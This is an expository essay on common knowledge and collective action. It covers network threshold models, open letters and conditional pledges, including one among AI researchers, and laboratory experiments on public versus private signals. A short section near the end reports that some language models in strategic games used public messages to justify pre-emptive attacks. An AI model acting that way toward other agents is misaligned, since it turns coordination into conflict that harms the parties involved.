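Morris and Shin also found that common p-belief is not enough for some intricate agreements. In their example, two generals want to meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end and an indoor restaurant at the other. They would prefer the bar on dry days and the restaurant on wet ones, but each wants to be as close as possible to the other. If the weather is common knowledge, they can choose the best spot for it. If it is only common p-belief, the only equilibrium is for both to go to the same spot whatever the weather, however close p is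 to 1. This difficulty arises because they can choose any point on the street. Similarly, workers can coordinate much more easily on whether to join a strike than on exactly how far to slow down work.

### Do people ever have common knowledge?

A widely used textbook by Ronald Fagin and colleagues describes common knowledge as a prerequisite for everyday coordination. Lederman disagrees. The generals' story and the e-mail game show that fully rational players need common knowledge to coordinate if their rationality is itself common knowledge. He thinks people should give up the assumption that it is, because without that assumption a few messages can be enough.

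In Ana and Ben's case, suppose Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that Ana would complain about any fault she knew of, whether or not his reply reached her. Otherwise, she is cautious and would join only if it did. After receiving one message, Ben puts the chance of her joining at 40% plus 47% of the remaining 60%, or about 68%, which is just enough for him to join. If Ana knows that he thinks this way, she can safely join once she gets his reply, even if she is cautious.

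Lederman calls the player who ignores the odds irrational, but someone who cared enough about the repair would behave the same way. His solution requires only that people think somebody may be willing to act without reassurance. Ricardo Lagos showed Chilean viewers that he was such a person when he accused Pinochet on live television.

Lederman goes further in *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017) and argues that people may never have common knowledge of anything. He imagines Alice and Bob looking at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. It seems obvious to both that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and obvious that the other finds it obvious too. But people don't judge heights in exactly the same way. For all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob would know, it looks 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on. After about 200 steps the chain reaches a mast of 100 cm, so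 by Aumann's test it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

Daniel Immerman replied that the chain breaks if there is a gap in the possibilities. If Alice and Bob knew somebody had stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm, neither would consider heights in that range. Immerman thinks such gaps are common. A plain announcement seems to have one, since a listener who hears "the machine is faulty" is unlikely to wonder whether her neighbour heard something slightly different. But listeners can be more or less attentive, and Lederman believes his argument applies to speech as well as sight.

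The philosopher Richmond Thomason sees the problem as a form of scepticism that needs a philosophical remedy, not a technical one. The comparison is helpful up to a point, because people claim to know that they have hands without first ruling out that they are dreaming, and they might claim common knowledge in a similar way. But Lederman's doubts are about real, small differences in perception, so they are harder to dismiss than the possibility of dreaming.

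Sceptics can also argue from Aumann's best-known theorem. He proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, update them correctly and have common knowledge of each other's current opinions, their opinions must be the same. But people often disagree openly. Sceptics can conclude that those who disagree lack common knowledge, although it is at least as likely that those people started with different probabilities.

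A more modest idea is that information can be public without being common knowledge in the technical sense. The philosopher Jane Heal called such information "completely open". Hardly anyone denies that Ana and Ben share such information when they hear the loudspeaker together, and it may be all that most people mean by common knowledge. Lederman suggests that a few layers of shared knowledge might account for the effects of public information, which would fit how people seem to think.

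However, openness alone doesn't explain much. Ana still has to decide whether the chance of Ben joining is above two-thirds, and hearing that the announcement was open doesn't help her. Common p-belief does give her a probability to compare with her threshold. Lederman rejects common p-belief too, because he thinks people never have even approximate common knowledge. If he is right, the calculation for the canteen notice is too simple, because it treats seeing the notice as all or nothing.

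Common knowledge cannot be a harmless simplification in the way that a frictionless surface is in physics. An object on a very smooth surface behaves almost as it would with no friction, but in the e-mail game, adding layers of knowledge brings the players no closer to what they would do with common knowledge. Economists who assume common knowledge as a simplification therefore need another reason to think real people will behave as their models predict.

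### What Chwe's argument needs

Chwe's argument works even if people lack common knowledge in the strict sense. Ana needs to be more than two-thirds sure that Ben will join. She might be that sure because she knows, for example, that he always keeps his word or that he is angry enough to go alone. Lederman's general attacks after receiving several messages because he decides that any sensible person would attack by now. He admits that common knowledge is missing but doesn't think that matters.

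Publicity is still a very efficient way to create such confidence. One notice that most people see, and expect others to see, can create confidence that an endless series of private confirmations cannot. This supports Chwe's claim that how people receive a message can matter as much as its content, but not the stronger claim that people need common knowledge to act together.

The weaker claim also makes it harder to infer a ceremony's purpose from its design. Crawford defended Chwe by arguing that common knowledge is so demanding that institutions which provide it often look very unusual. If 95% confidence is enough, many ordinary arrangements provide sufficient publicity, so fewer institutions need an unusual design.

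But the weaker claim is easier to test. With Ana and Ben's payoffs, nobody should act on a notice that each person has only a 60% chance of seeing, since joining would be worth at most 1.8. At 75%, joining would be worth 2.25, and they could act together. Raising the chance from 80% to 95% would mainly reduce the number of people who go to the manager and find themselves alone.

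## A model of the open letter: thresholds, networks and signatures

Ana and Ben each knew that the other would complain about a faulty machine if they could do it together. In a larger workforce, people may know this only about the few colleagues they talk to. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) models such a group. Each person has a threshold, the number of participants, including herself, that she needs before she will join. People who talk to each other know each other's thresholds but nothing about anyone else's. They join only if they are certain that enough others will.

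### The square and the kite

In Chwe's main example, each of four people will join if at least three of them take part. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev sit around a square table and talk only to the people next to them, so Ana talks to Ben and Dev but not to Carla, who sits opposite her. All four are willing to join on that condition, but nobody does.

Ana knows that she, Ben and Dev would make three. But she has never talked to Carla, who might refuse to join no matter what the others do. In that case Ben, who does talk to Carla, would know of only two willing people, himself and Ana, and would stay out. Dev would stay out for the same reason. Ana can't rule this out, so she stays out. Ben has the same worry about Dev, Carla about Ana, and Dev about Ben, so they stay out too. Each of them knows that enough people are willing, but nobody knows that anybody else knows it.

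Now suppose that Ana talks to Carla instead of Dev. Ana, Ben and Carla form a triangle, and Dev talks only to Carla. Ana knows that Ben and Carla are willing and that they talk to each other, so she knows that each of them has also found two willing colleagues. Ben and Carla can reason the same way about the other two members of the triangle, so all three join without needing Dev. Dev knows only that Carla is willing, so he stays out, although he would gladly have been the fourth.

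Both groups have four pairs of people who talk. The kite does better because Ana's friends know each other. Chwe used this to explain a puzzle in research on protest. News travels faster through acquaintances than through close friends, who mostly know the same people. Yet the sociologist Doug McAdam found that potential volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign in Mississippi were more likely to take part if they had a close friend among the others, while having an acquaintance among them made no difference. But close friends also influence each other in other ways, and the effect disappeared when McAdam and a colleague accounted for which organisations people belonged to. In Chwe's simulations, close ties work better than scattered ties when thresholds are low, but worse when thresholds are high.

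Few people wait for certainty before they act. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the example with only Ana and Ben, and everyone at the square table plans to join if both neighbours are willing. Ben and Dev will then join if Carla is willing and stay out if she isn't. Ana should join if she thinks the chance that Carla is willing is above two-thirds. If the others are as confident about the person opposite them, all four will join. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) develops a similar idea for large networks. In these networks, groups in which everyone talks to everyone else are often too small for Chwe's original model to predict any action.

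People may also assume that their friends know what they know. Liddell and DeDeo (2015), in *Common Knowledge on Networks*, call such people egoists. If all four people at the square table were willing egoists, they would all join and succeed. But if Carla were unwilling, Ana would still count three willing people and join alone, because Ben and Dev would each count only two and stay behind.

### A letter in a workplace of 100

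Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and 60 of them would walk out over a dangerous project if at least 40 people in total did so. The other 40 would never walk out. Each employee guesses that only 20 are willing, so nobody walks out, which seems to confirm the guess. Social scientists call this widespread mistake about other people's views pluralistic ignorance.

If 40 willing employees had to reach certainty by talking in pairs, they would need 780 conversations, one for each pair. A public list of names can replace those conversations. The table compares the list with some alternatives, assuming for now that everyone who signs is willing to walk out.

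| What the organisers do | How many the employees now think are willing | Can the walkout go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish 60 names | 60 | Yes |
| Publish a verified count of 60, without names | 60, if they trust whoever checked it | Yes, with more doubt |
| Give the count of 60 to management only | Still 20 | No |
| Publish 30 names | About 30 | Probably not |

Once 60 names are public, each willing employee can see that there are 20 more names than she needs, and that her colleagues can see this too. Everyone staying at their desks is still an equilibrium, so the organisers should also name a day. Sending the number to each employee separately would be much less useful, for the same reason that the inspector's separate letters were.

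Anonymous signatures protect people from their manager. If a lawyer or a union checks that all 60 signers work at the firm and everyone trusts the result, employees learn the same total as they would from a list of names. But they can't tell whether it includes their friends or the engineers whose absence would stop the project, and nobody can later ask a signer why she stayed at her desk. In *Overthrowing the dictator*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García predict that when people's willingness to revolt is private, a revolt always succeeds if they can see each earlier person's decision, but may succeed or fail if they can see only the total number of participants.

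A count that goes only to management has no participation effect on the employees, but it might still get the project cancelled. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, treat protest as a way for citizens to pass on what they know to a policy maker. A manager might likewise conclude that a project that worries 60 employees is probably bad. She might also fear a walkout, but she has little reason to as long as she keeps the number to herself.

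Publishing 30 names could be worse than publishing nothing. It raises the typical guess from 20 to 30, which is still ten short. Before the list came out, the manager might have worried, and a few optimistic employees might have hoped, that 50 people were ready to leave. Now they have all seen that only 30 signed. Barberà and Jackson (2016) found something similar in a model of revolutions. People may revolt when they know very little about each other or when they know a lot, but if each knows about only a few others, staying at home can be the only equilibrium.

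The harm depends on readers assuming that the 30 signers are the only people willing to walk out. If they instead assume that at least ten willing colleagues were afraid to sign, they may still walk out, provided they also expect each other to assume the same.

Organisers can avoid publishing too early by quietly collecting enough names first. Chwe's later model, in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000), placed people in stages from first adopters to late ones. De Jaegher (2009) extended it in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game* and found that a core group works in any population if its members all talk to each other and it is large enough for the most cautious person. Everyone else needs to hear only from the core. In this firm the core would be 40 people, who could sign the letter first.

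A smaller start depends on a chain of followers. In sociologist Mark Granovetter's example, one person will act alone, a second will follow the first, a third will follow two people, and so on through the crowd. If the first person decides she will act only with someone else, nobody acts. Chwe found that this fragility depends largely on people passing information in only one direction. If the first two can talk to each other, they may be able to start together.

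### Why a signature may show little

So far, we have assumed that everyone who signs would walk out. But signing may be cheap talk, meaning that it involves no sacrifice and doesn't commit the signer to anything. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) suggest two tests for whether to believe a message about someone's plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once others believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true.

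When Ana tells Ben that she will complain with him, her message is self-committing, because she wants to complain if he does. In the original table she also had no motive to mislead him, since staying out was worth 2 to her whatever he did. Now suppose that a complaint from Ben alone would get the machine partly repaired, so that staying out while he complains is worth 2.5 to her. Complaining together is still best for both, at 3 each. But Ana would now like Ben to complain even if she plans to stay out, so she would promise to join him whatever she planned to do. In 1990 Robert Aumann argued that such a promise gives the listener no information. Farrell and Rabin thought the argument had merit but suspected that people would often coordinate anyway.

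Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the argument on students in Manchester. Both members of each pair announced what they intended to do and then chose. When playing safe paid the same whatever the other person did, those who announced the risky joint option went through with it 87% of the time. When playing safe paid more if the other person took the risk, they went through with it only 45% of the time, although about as many had announced it. If the 60 signers at the firm kept their word at the first rate, about 52 would walk out. At the second rate, only 27 would, and the walkout would fail.

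Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found much more coordination with payoffs that gave people the same motive to mislead. One person in each pair wrote down an intention before both chose, and both took the joint option 86% of the time. Without messages, both did so between 13% and 21% of the time, depending on the payoffs. Risk doesn't explain the gap between the two experiments, because one of Charness's games required the same confidence in the other player, seven-eighths, as the Manchester game in which promises failed. The form of the messages may explain it, since Charness had one person write on paper while the Manchester students both announced their plans by computer.

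Charness also had some senders choose first and write their message afterwards, and the messages then helped much less. This matters for letters because some signers have not yet decided what they will do, while others have already decided to stay at their desks but would like their colleagues to walk out. In a prisoner's dilemma, most of Charness's senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did.

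Vague wording adds to the uncertainty. If the letter says only that "we have concerns about this project", 90 employees might sign it, including 30 who would never walk out. A reader who thinks two-thirds of the signers would walk out will correctly estimate 60, but one who thinks only a third would will estimate 30 and stay at work. Each reader also has to guess how her colleagues will interpret the same 90 names. A vague message can still be informative, though. Farrell and Rabin describe a model in which a worker would like to exaggerate her ability slightly. Her employer can't believe a precise claim, but can believe a rough one if claiming the next category up would put her in a job she couldn't do.

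A signer may also agree with every word of a letter without intending to act. According to Fortune (2026), the July 2026 statement by employees of rival AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. One signer told Axios that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), but people could sign the statement without being ready to stop work themselves.

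### What makes a signature informative

Signatures are better evidence when signing is risky. Suppose the 100 employees have to sign openly and could harm their chances of promotion by doing so. The 30 who would never walk out might then refuse, along with 15 of the 60 who would. The list would shrink from 90 names to 45, but readers could be much more confident that at least 40 people would act. Barberà and Jackson make the same point about mass protests, which show how many people are willing to take a risk, whereas messages on social media may not. Organisers can easily make signing too risky, though. If the threat to promotion frightened off half of the willing employees, the list would have only 30 names.

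Checking identities burdens signers much less. It stops outsiders from inflating the number of signatures and opponents from adding false names to discredit the list. But it can't show what the real employees will do.

The names on an open letter let readers judge whether a particular colleague usually keeps her word. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared laboratory games in which people exchanged messages with games in which they saw what their opponents had done in the previous round. Both helped, and which helped more depended on the game. A signed letter can provide both kinds of information, since each signature is a promise and readers may remember which signatories turned up last time.

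### Pledges that wait for enough people

A conditional pledge addresses the fear of acting alone. The employees might sign a promise to walk out on 1 March if at least 50 people have signed by then, with the names kept secret until the total reaches 50. An employee who guesses that only 20 are willing can still sign, because she will have to walk out only if at least 49 others have signed too, and her manager won't learn her name if the total falls short. All 60 can therefore sign even if each of them believes that hardly anyone else agrees.

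A trigger of 50 leaves room for ten people to break their promise. With a trigger of 40, a single no-show could ruin the walkout, although each signer would know that the others could not succeed without her. Neither number solves Aumann's problem, because someone who wants the walkout to happen without her can sign to help reach the total and then stay at her desk.

In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a pledge of this kind for people who build advanced AI. If at least N employees from each leading company signed, every signer would "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. The post left both numbers open and proposed surveying researchers first to see whether any version would attract them. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work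 but refuse to do anything except safety research. The tentative list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Requiring N people from each company addresses the fear that rivals would race ahead during the pause. One commenter on the post estimated that the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need researchers at xAI to take part. But the requirement also lets a single company block everyone. If N were 50 and one company had only 49 signatures, thousands of signatures elsewhere would have no effect. The author thought there might be a version that did not depend on researchers in China, who could face consequences beyond losing their jobs.

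A website would keep signers' names secret until the pledge took effect but publish running totals for each company under labels such as "Org. A". Researchers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect, but if one company fell short, they would not know which colleagues to approach. The totals could also expose weakness, as the list of 30 did. The author argued that even a failed pledge would help, because it would show that governments should not rely on the industry to regulate itself. Opponents could just as easily cite it as evidence that researchers are not very worried.

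The website would also have to confirm where each person works without alerting the employer, and the author knew of no risk-free way to check a work e-mail address. Signers would still face risks after the pledge took effect. Those in the United States on H-1B visas, for example, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. Having many colleagues in the same position might make dismissal less likely, but it would not extend the visa.

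Companies could also make promises that depend on something other than the number of participants. In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, several developers agree to pause if any of their models fails a set of safety evaluations. Because the trigger is evidence of danger, the developers would need to trust the evaluations as well as each other.

### A checklist for real statements

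The table lists what an observer should expect if a statement worked mainly by showing people how many others would act, and what to expect if it worked mainly by changing their minds about its subject.

| Question | Participation effect | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted afterwards? | Mostly people who already agreed | Many people who had disagreed or had no view |
| Which beliefs changed? | Estimates of how many others would join | Views on the subject itself |
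| Did publicity matter? | The same text had less effect in private | It had a similar effect in private |
| Did the number of signers matter? | Mostly when it passed people's thresholds | More signers made the claim gradually more convincing |
| Whose names mattered? | People who could take part | People with relevant expertise, including outsiders |
| What did people do? | Things worth doing only with others | Also things they could do alone |
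| What did a low number do? | It discouraged people who agreed | It left most of their views unchanged |

Chwe cites Anna Harvey's finding that Americans are more likely to identify with a political party in states where voters can register their affiliation publicly, and he takes this as a sign that partisanship is a coordination problem. He also cites Juliet Schor's finding that women are more likely to buy expensive brands of lipstick, which they use in public, than of facial cleanser, which they use at home. But people also behave differently in public because they want to impress others or fear their disapproval, so a difference between public and private behavior is stronger evidence of coordination when people's estimates of how many others will join have changed as well.

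Surveys of protesters have often asked whether participants' friends took part, and Chwe suggests also asking whether those friends knew each other. In simulations by Liddell and DeDeo, tasks that require common knowledge mostly attract people from tightly knit parts of a network, whereas a habit that spreads by imitation reaches nearly everyone at similar rates. A widely read letter would weaken this pattern, because it gives strangers the common knowledge that otherwise only close friends have.

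The timing of a concession can help show why a manager gave way. If she cancelled the project as soon as she privately received the count of 60, she may have decided that so many employees were probably right. If she had known the count for a month and cancelled only when the organisers published it, she was more likely reacting to what the employees had just learned about each other.

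## Economic experiments on public and private signals

If a public statement works partly by showing people what others will do, people who want to act together should respond more to public information than to private information of the same accuracy. Economists can test this in a laboratory, where they control the payoffs and who sees which information. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how large the difference should be.

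### Guessing the truth and guessing each other

In Morris and Shin's model, each person in a large group picks a number, trying to be close both to an unknown true value and to the numbers everyone else picks. She puts weight r, between 0 and 1, on matching the others and weight 1 − r on matching the true value. They took the idea from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to people in a newspaper beauty contest trying to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

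Everyone sees the same public estimate of the true value, and each person also gets a private estimate of her own. Both contain random errors. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise estimate is usually closer to the truth. If a is the precision of the public signal and b that of the private one, then in equilibrium each person picks a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the public signal is

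a / (a + b(1 − r)).

Suppose the two signals are equally precise, with a = b = 1, and r is 0.5. The weight on the public signal is then 1/1.5, or two-thirds. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give it one-half. If the public estimate is 60 and Ana's private estimate is 40, her best guess of the truth is 50, but she should pick about 53.

She leans towards 60 because she knows Ben has seen it too. She doesn't know his private estimate, but her best guess is that it is 50, like the truth. She therefore expects him to believe that the truth is about 55, halfway between 50 and 60. She expects him to think that she believes 57.5, and each further layer of beliefs about beliefs moves half the remaining distance to 60. The more she wants to match him, the more weight she gives these higher layers.

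The formula separates two effects of a public signal. In this example, Ana gives the signal a weight of one half because it informs her about the truth (a persuasion effect), and an additional sixth because it helps her predict other people's choices (a participation effect).

### Can public information do harm?

The extra weight on the public signal does harm when the signal is wrong, because everyone then errs in the same direction. In Morris and Shin's model, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so the group as a whole benefits only from accuracy. They showed that making the public signal slightly more precise reduces welfare whenever a/b is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r).

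For example, if r is 0.75 and the private signal has a precision of 1, the average squared error is 1 when there is no public signal. Adding a poor public signal, with a precision of one-eighth, raises the error to 1.33. Someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of one-ninth, but people give it one-third because they expect others to rely on it.

Many readers took this as a warning to central banks to say less. In a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) argued that the model favours openness. More precise public information can do harm only if people care more about matching than about the truth and the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private one. He thought such an imprecise public signal extremely unlikely, because central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any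 single trader. If the public signal in the example were as precise as the private one, the average squared error would be 0.68, well below the error with no public signal.

In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that a public signal may have to be quite precise to be better than none. At r = 0.95, it needs at least 90% of the precision of the private signal. They also noted that public and private signals can share an error when a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the original warning becomes considerably stronger if the central bank acts on what it knows as well as announcing it.

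The dispute matters less for strikes and open letters, because Ana and Ben both gain if they go to the manager together. When the economist Michael Woodford changed the model so that coordination benefits everyone, more precise public information always raised welfare. But shared errors are still a problem. If the experts who sign a warning all relied on the same faulty study, a long list of signatures will make readers too confident in the warning, and their wish to act together will make them rely on it even more.

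### Fifteen students and a speculative attack

Traders who sell a weak currency profit only if enough others sell too. If everyone knows exactly how weak the currency is, there is a middle range of weakness in which everyone selling and no one selling can both be equilibria. If traders instead have slightly inaccurate private estimates, as in the "global games" that Carlsson and van Damme studied, there may be only one equilibrium.

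*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) gives a compact version in which people choose whether to attack a regime. Attacking costs t, and if at least a share θ of the population attacks, the regime falls and each attacker receives 1. If people have only nearly exact private estimates of θ, attacks succeed only when θ is below 1 − t. A person whose estimate is at this boundary can't tell whether others' estimates are higher or lower than hers, so every share of attackers from zero to 100% seems equally likely to her. Her chance of success is therefore 1 − θ, and she attacks if this is more than t. With a cost of 0.4, people can bring down a regime that falls when half of them attack, but they don't attack one that falls when 70% do, although they would all gain by attacking it together.

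*Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2002) reports a test of these ideas on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of 15 people. The instructions didn't mention currencies or attacks. Students chose between option A, which paid a guaranteed 20 or 50 points, and option B, which paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y ranged from 10 to 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In most sessions, the number required was ten when Y was 40 but only five when Y was 60. In 13 sessions everyone saw the exact value of Y, and in the other 12 each student saw a private hint that could be up to 10 points too high or too low. Students made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds, and average earnings ranged from €14 to €22 depending on the session.

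Nearly all the students learned to choose A when Y or their hint was low and B when it was high. The table shows roughly how high Y had to be for B to succeed in the sessions with these numbers and first-time players.

| Certain payoff from A | Lowest Y at which everyone could gain from B | B succeeded above, public information | B succeeded above, private hints | Predicted switching point, private hints |
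|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 41.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 52.8 | 54.7 | 66.0 |

Public information helped the groups coordinate only slightly. Across all sessions, it lowered the switching point by 2.45 points, which made joint success about three percentage points more likely. The range of Y in which B sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed was a little narrower with public information than with private hints, although some economists had worried that public information would make attacks unpredictable because it allows more than one equilibrium. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004) reports these results. An earlier experiment by Antonio Cabrales and colleagues, with only five possible values of Y, had found no significant difference between public and private information.

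Even the small effect may not be due to publicity, because the private hints were also less accurate than the public number. Giving every student in a public session the same inaccurate hint would have made the comparison cleaner. After each round, the students also saw how many people had chosen B, so those with private hints soon had good evidence about each other's behaviour.

That evidence seems to have mattered more than publicity. When A paid 20, groups that had already played with A paying 50 switched to B at a threshold about 5 points lower than groups that had not. Heinemann and colleagues suggested that these students trusted their group more because they had seen it coordinate on an easier task. This is also a participation effect, but it comes from watching what people did, not from an announcement.

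The students with public information behaved roughly as if each thought that any other student had a two-thirds chance of choosing B. The researchers arrived at this figure after seeing the data, so it doesn't confirm a prediction. In Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009), people played similar games once each, and the researchers measured how uncertain each player was about the others. Most underestimated the chance of success when the action needed few participants and overestimated it when many were needed. If employees make the same mistakes, an accurate count of supporters would help a small protest and could discourage a large one.

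### How much weight people give to a public signal

In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) tested Morris and Shin's formula directly. They recruited 288 people in Strasbourg, mostly students, for 18 sessions. In each round, a computer paired the players at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Each pair saw a shared public signal, and each player also saw a private one. Every signal was within 10 of the hidden number, so the public and private signals were equally accurate. Each player then chose a number and lost points for its distance from the hidden number, their partner's choice, or both. Players earned an average of €24 for about 90 minutes.

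By changing the penalties, the researchers could set r and see how much weight people put on the public signal.

| Importance of matching (r) | Weight in equilibrium | Weight people gave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48–49% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 51–52% |
| 0.5, after a game of pure matching | 67% | 56–59% |
| 0.5, before that game | 67% | 52–54% |
| 1 (pure matching) | 100% | 67–82% |

Players gave the public signal more weight as matching became more important, as the theory predicts, but less weight than in equilibrium. At r = 0.5, the participation effect should have added about 17 percentage points to the weight, but it added only six to nine for players who had already tried pure matching with both signals, and two to four for those who had not. Players did not move closer to the equilibrium as they repeated the r = 0.5 game, so they apparently learned something from a few rounds of pure matching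 that they did not learn from the mixed game.

Cornand and Heinemann thought that most people reason only a step or two ahead. A player who assumes that her partner weighs both signals equally, and responds as well as she can to that, would give the public signal a weight of 62.5% at r = 0.5. The first group came fairly close to this, while the second hardly went beyond equal weights. When asked about their partners' beliefs, players also underestimated how much the public signal revealed about those beliefs. This accounted for only part of the shortfall in the public signal's weight. The published abstract (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013) mentions only this second explanation.

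Some of the later sessions also included a round of pure matching in which players had only one kind of signal. Pairs with only a public signal averaged 92 of a possible 100 points per decision, and pairs with only private signals averaged 10. Since the two kinds of signal were equally accurate, the difference is very clear evidence of the value of publicity. It is an easy test for the theory, though, because two people who want to name the same number and can both see one on the screen have an obvious answer.

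Even so, many players who had both a public and a private number did not simply follow the public one. They gave the private number some weight, although it was useless for matching, and pairs who played this game early in the experiment averaged only 77 points. Similarly, an employee who hears a clear public call to walk out on Friday may hesitate because of a private hunch that has no bearing on whether her colleagues will go.

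These results also affect the dispute about central banks. Cornand and Heinemann calculated that if people think only two steps ahead, more precise public information always raises welfare, even in Morris and Shin's original model. The calculations also weakened the case for their earlier recommendation to give precise information to only some traders.

Participants in the Strasbourg experiment could hardly miss the public signal, but people outside the laboratory have to choose what to read. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* adds this choice to the model. Someone who wants to match others should give public announcements both more attention and more weight. Both effects appeared in the paper's experiment but were weaker than predicted, partly because participants gave the announcements too little attention.

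### Advice for the next group

Coordination is hardest when a single person can spoil the result. In a minimum-effort game, everyone chooses how hard to work, and the lowest effort determines what the group achieves. For example, each player might pick a level from 1 to 7 and earn twice the lowest level in the group, minus their own level. If all pick 7, each earns 7, and if all pick 1, each earns 1. But if one picks 1 while the rest pick 7, the rest lose 5 each. Heinemann and colleagues report that when John Van Huyck and his co-authors ran such games in 1990, pairs reached the best outcome, while groups of 14 to 16 never did better than the safest choice.

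Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, tested whether advice could solve this problem. Players took part in "generations", and each group left advice for the next, which received it privately, as almost common knowledge, or as common knowledge. Advice was most effective when it was common knowledge.

This supports Chwe more directly than the currency experiment does. Advice to pick the highest number also gives players a focal point, which the inspector's canteen announcement alone didn't provide. The signals in the Frankfurt and Strasbourg experiments only described the situation, and players had to work out what others would do.

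### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to run coordination games with language models in place of students. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models went to war less often overall when they could send each other public messages. They cited peaceful play in their messages, which helped to keep the peace. But some models used the messages to justify attacking first. About 49% of GPT-5's public messages openly used language of dominance or pre-emption, compared with 0.2% of those from Anthropic's Sonnet. Public messages can therefore coordinate players on conflict as well as on peace, much as Friday prayers could support either a ruler or a rebellion.

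*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) varied what the models were told about their partners. When a model was told that it was playing against a copy of itself, it looked for a focal point much more often. Without that information, it more often tried to guess what the other player would naturally choose.

The results of both experiments are more relevant to how AI systems might coordinate with each other, and neither shows how people respond to publicity. The first compared public messages with no messages, so it can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of communication itself. Employees also can't be as sure of a colleague as a model can be of its partner once it learns that the partner is an exact copy.

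### From the laboratory to a walkout

The students in these experiments had no opinions about the hidden number and no loyalty to the other players, which rules out most other explanations for why a ceremony or a letter works, such as excitement or respect for the signatories. Publicity still affected their choices, and the effect grew when players cared more about matching each other. It was small when they cared equally about matching and about getting close to the hidden number. In the pure matching game, players gave the public signal most of the weight. An employee deciding whether to join a walkout may be closer to that game, because walking out alone achieves so little.

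The laboratory also removed much of the uncertainty that a letter is supposed to reduce. Every student in Frankfurt knew what the others would earn from each choice and how many people B needed. Employees usually don't know how many people a walkout needs or which colleagues would be willing to take part. They can learn something about both from a list of names, so a letter might have a larger effect than these experiments suggest. But the students had no reason to doubt the number on the screen, whereas people reading a letter may suspect that some signers don't mean it. Psychologists' stag-hunt experiments deal more directly with what partners know about each other.

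Most walkouts also differ from the experiment in having no practice rounds, so the first round is probably the better guide to them. In the first round in Frankfurt, about 11 of the 15 students in a session chose consistently and avoided options that were certain to be worse. By the second round, after seeing the results, nearly 13 did. Even with practice, no group in the public sessions settled on a pattern that needed more than 12 of its 15 members, which is a good reason for organisers to allow for people who don't turn up.

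The stakes were also low. A student in Frankfurt who chose B when too few others did usually gave up between 5 and 13 cents. An employee who walks out with too few colleagues could lose her job. She might study the list of names much more carefully than a student studies a number on a screen, or she might be too frightened to act on any list. Experiments with payoffs this small can't show which is more likely.

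## Psychological experiments on how people recognise common knowledge

The students in Frankfurt and Strasbourg all knew that the other players were getting information too. Psychologists at Harvard have run experiments in which participants can't assume this. Ana was in the same position as these participants when the inspector wrote to her separately and she could not tell whether Ben had a letter.

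### The butcher and the baker

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) paired people online as a butcher and a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns, which earned her a larger profit only if the butcher made hot dogs. Hot dogs were worth making only when their price was high. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, 1,033 people took part in four experiments.

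Some bakers heard the price from a messenger and didn't know what the butcher knew. Others also learned that the messenger had told the butcher, who didn't know that the bakers knew. A third group knew that the butcher knew they had learned the price. The rest heard the price over a loudspeaker.

Kyle Thomas, the lead author, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of people tried to work together after a private message, 50% when they had shared knowledge, and 85% after the loudspeaker announcement. Steven Pinker, a co-author, gave slightly different figures of about 10%, just under half, and about 90% in a 2016 talk reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

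These differences are far larger than the effect of public information in the Frankfurt experiment. But about half of the increase came from telling people that their partner knew the price, which no student in Frankfurt had reason to doubt. The further rise from 50% to 85% is a better measure of the effect of publicity, and it is still large.

Many of the people with shared knowledge may have been taking a bigger risk than they realised. A butcher who doesn't know that the baker has heard the price is in the same position as someone with a private message, and only 10% to 15% of people with private messages tried to work together. A baker who made buns for such a butcher would usually have had nobody to sell them with.

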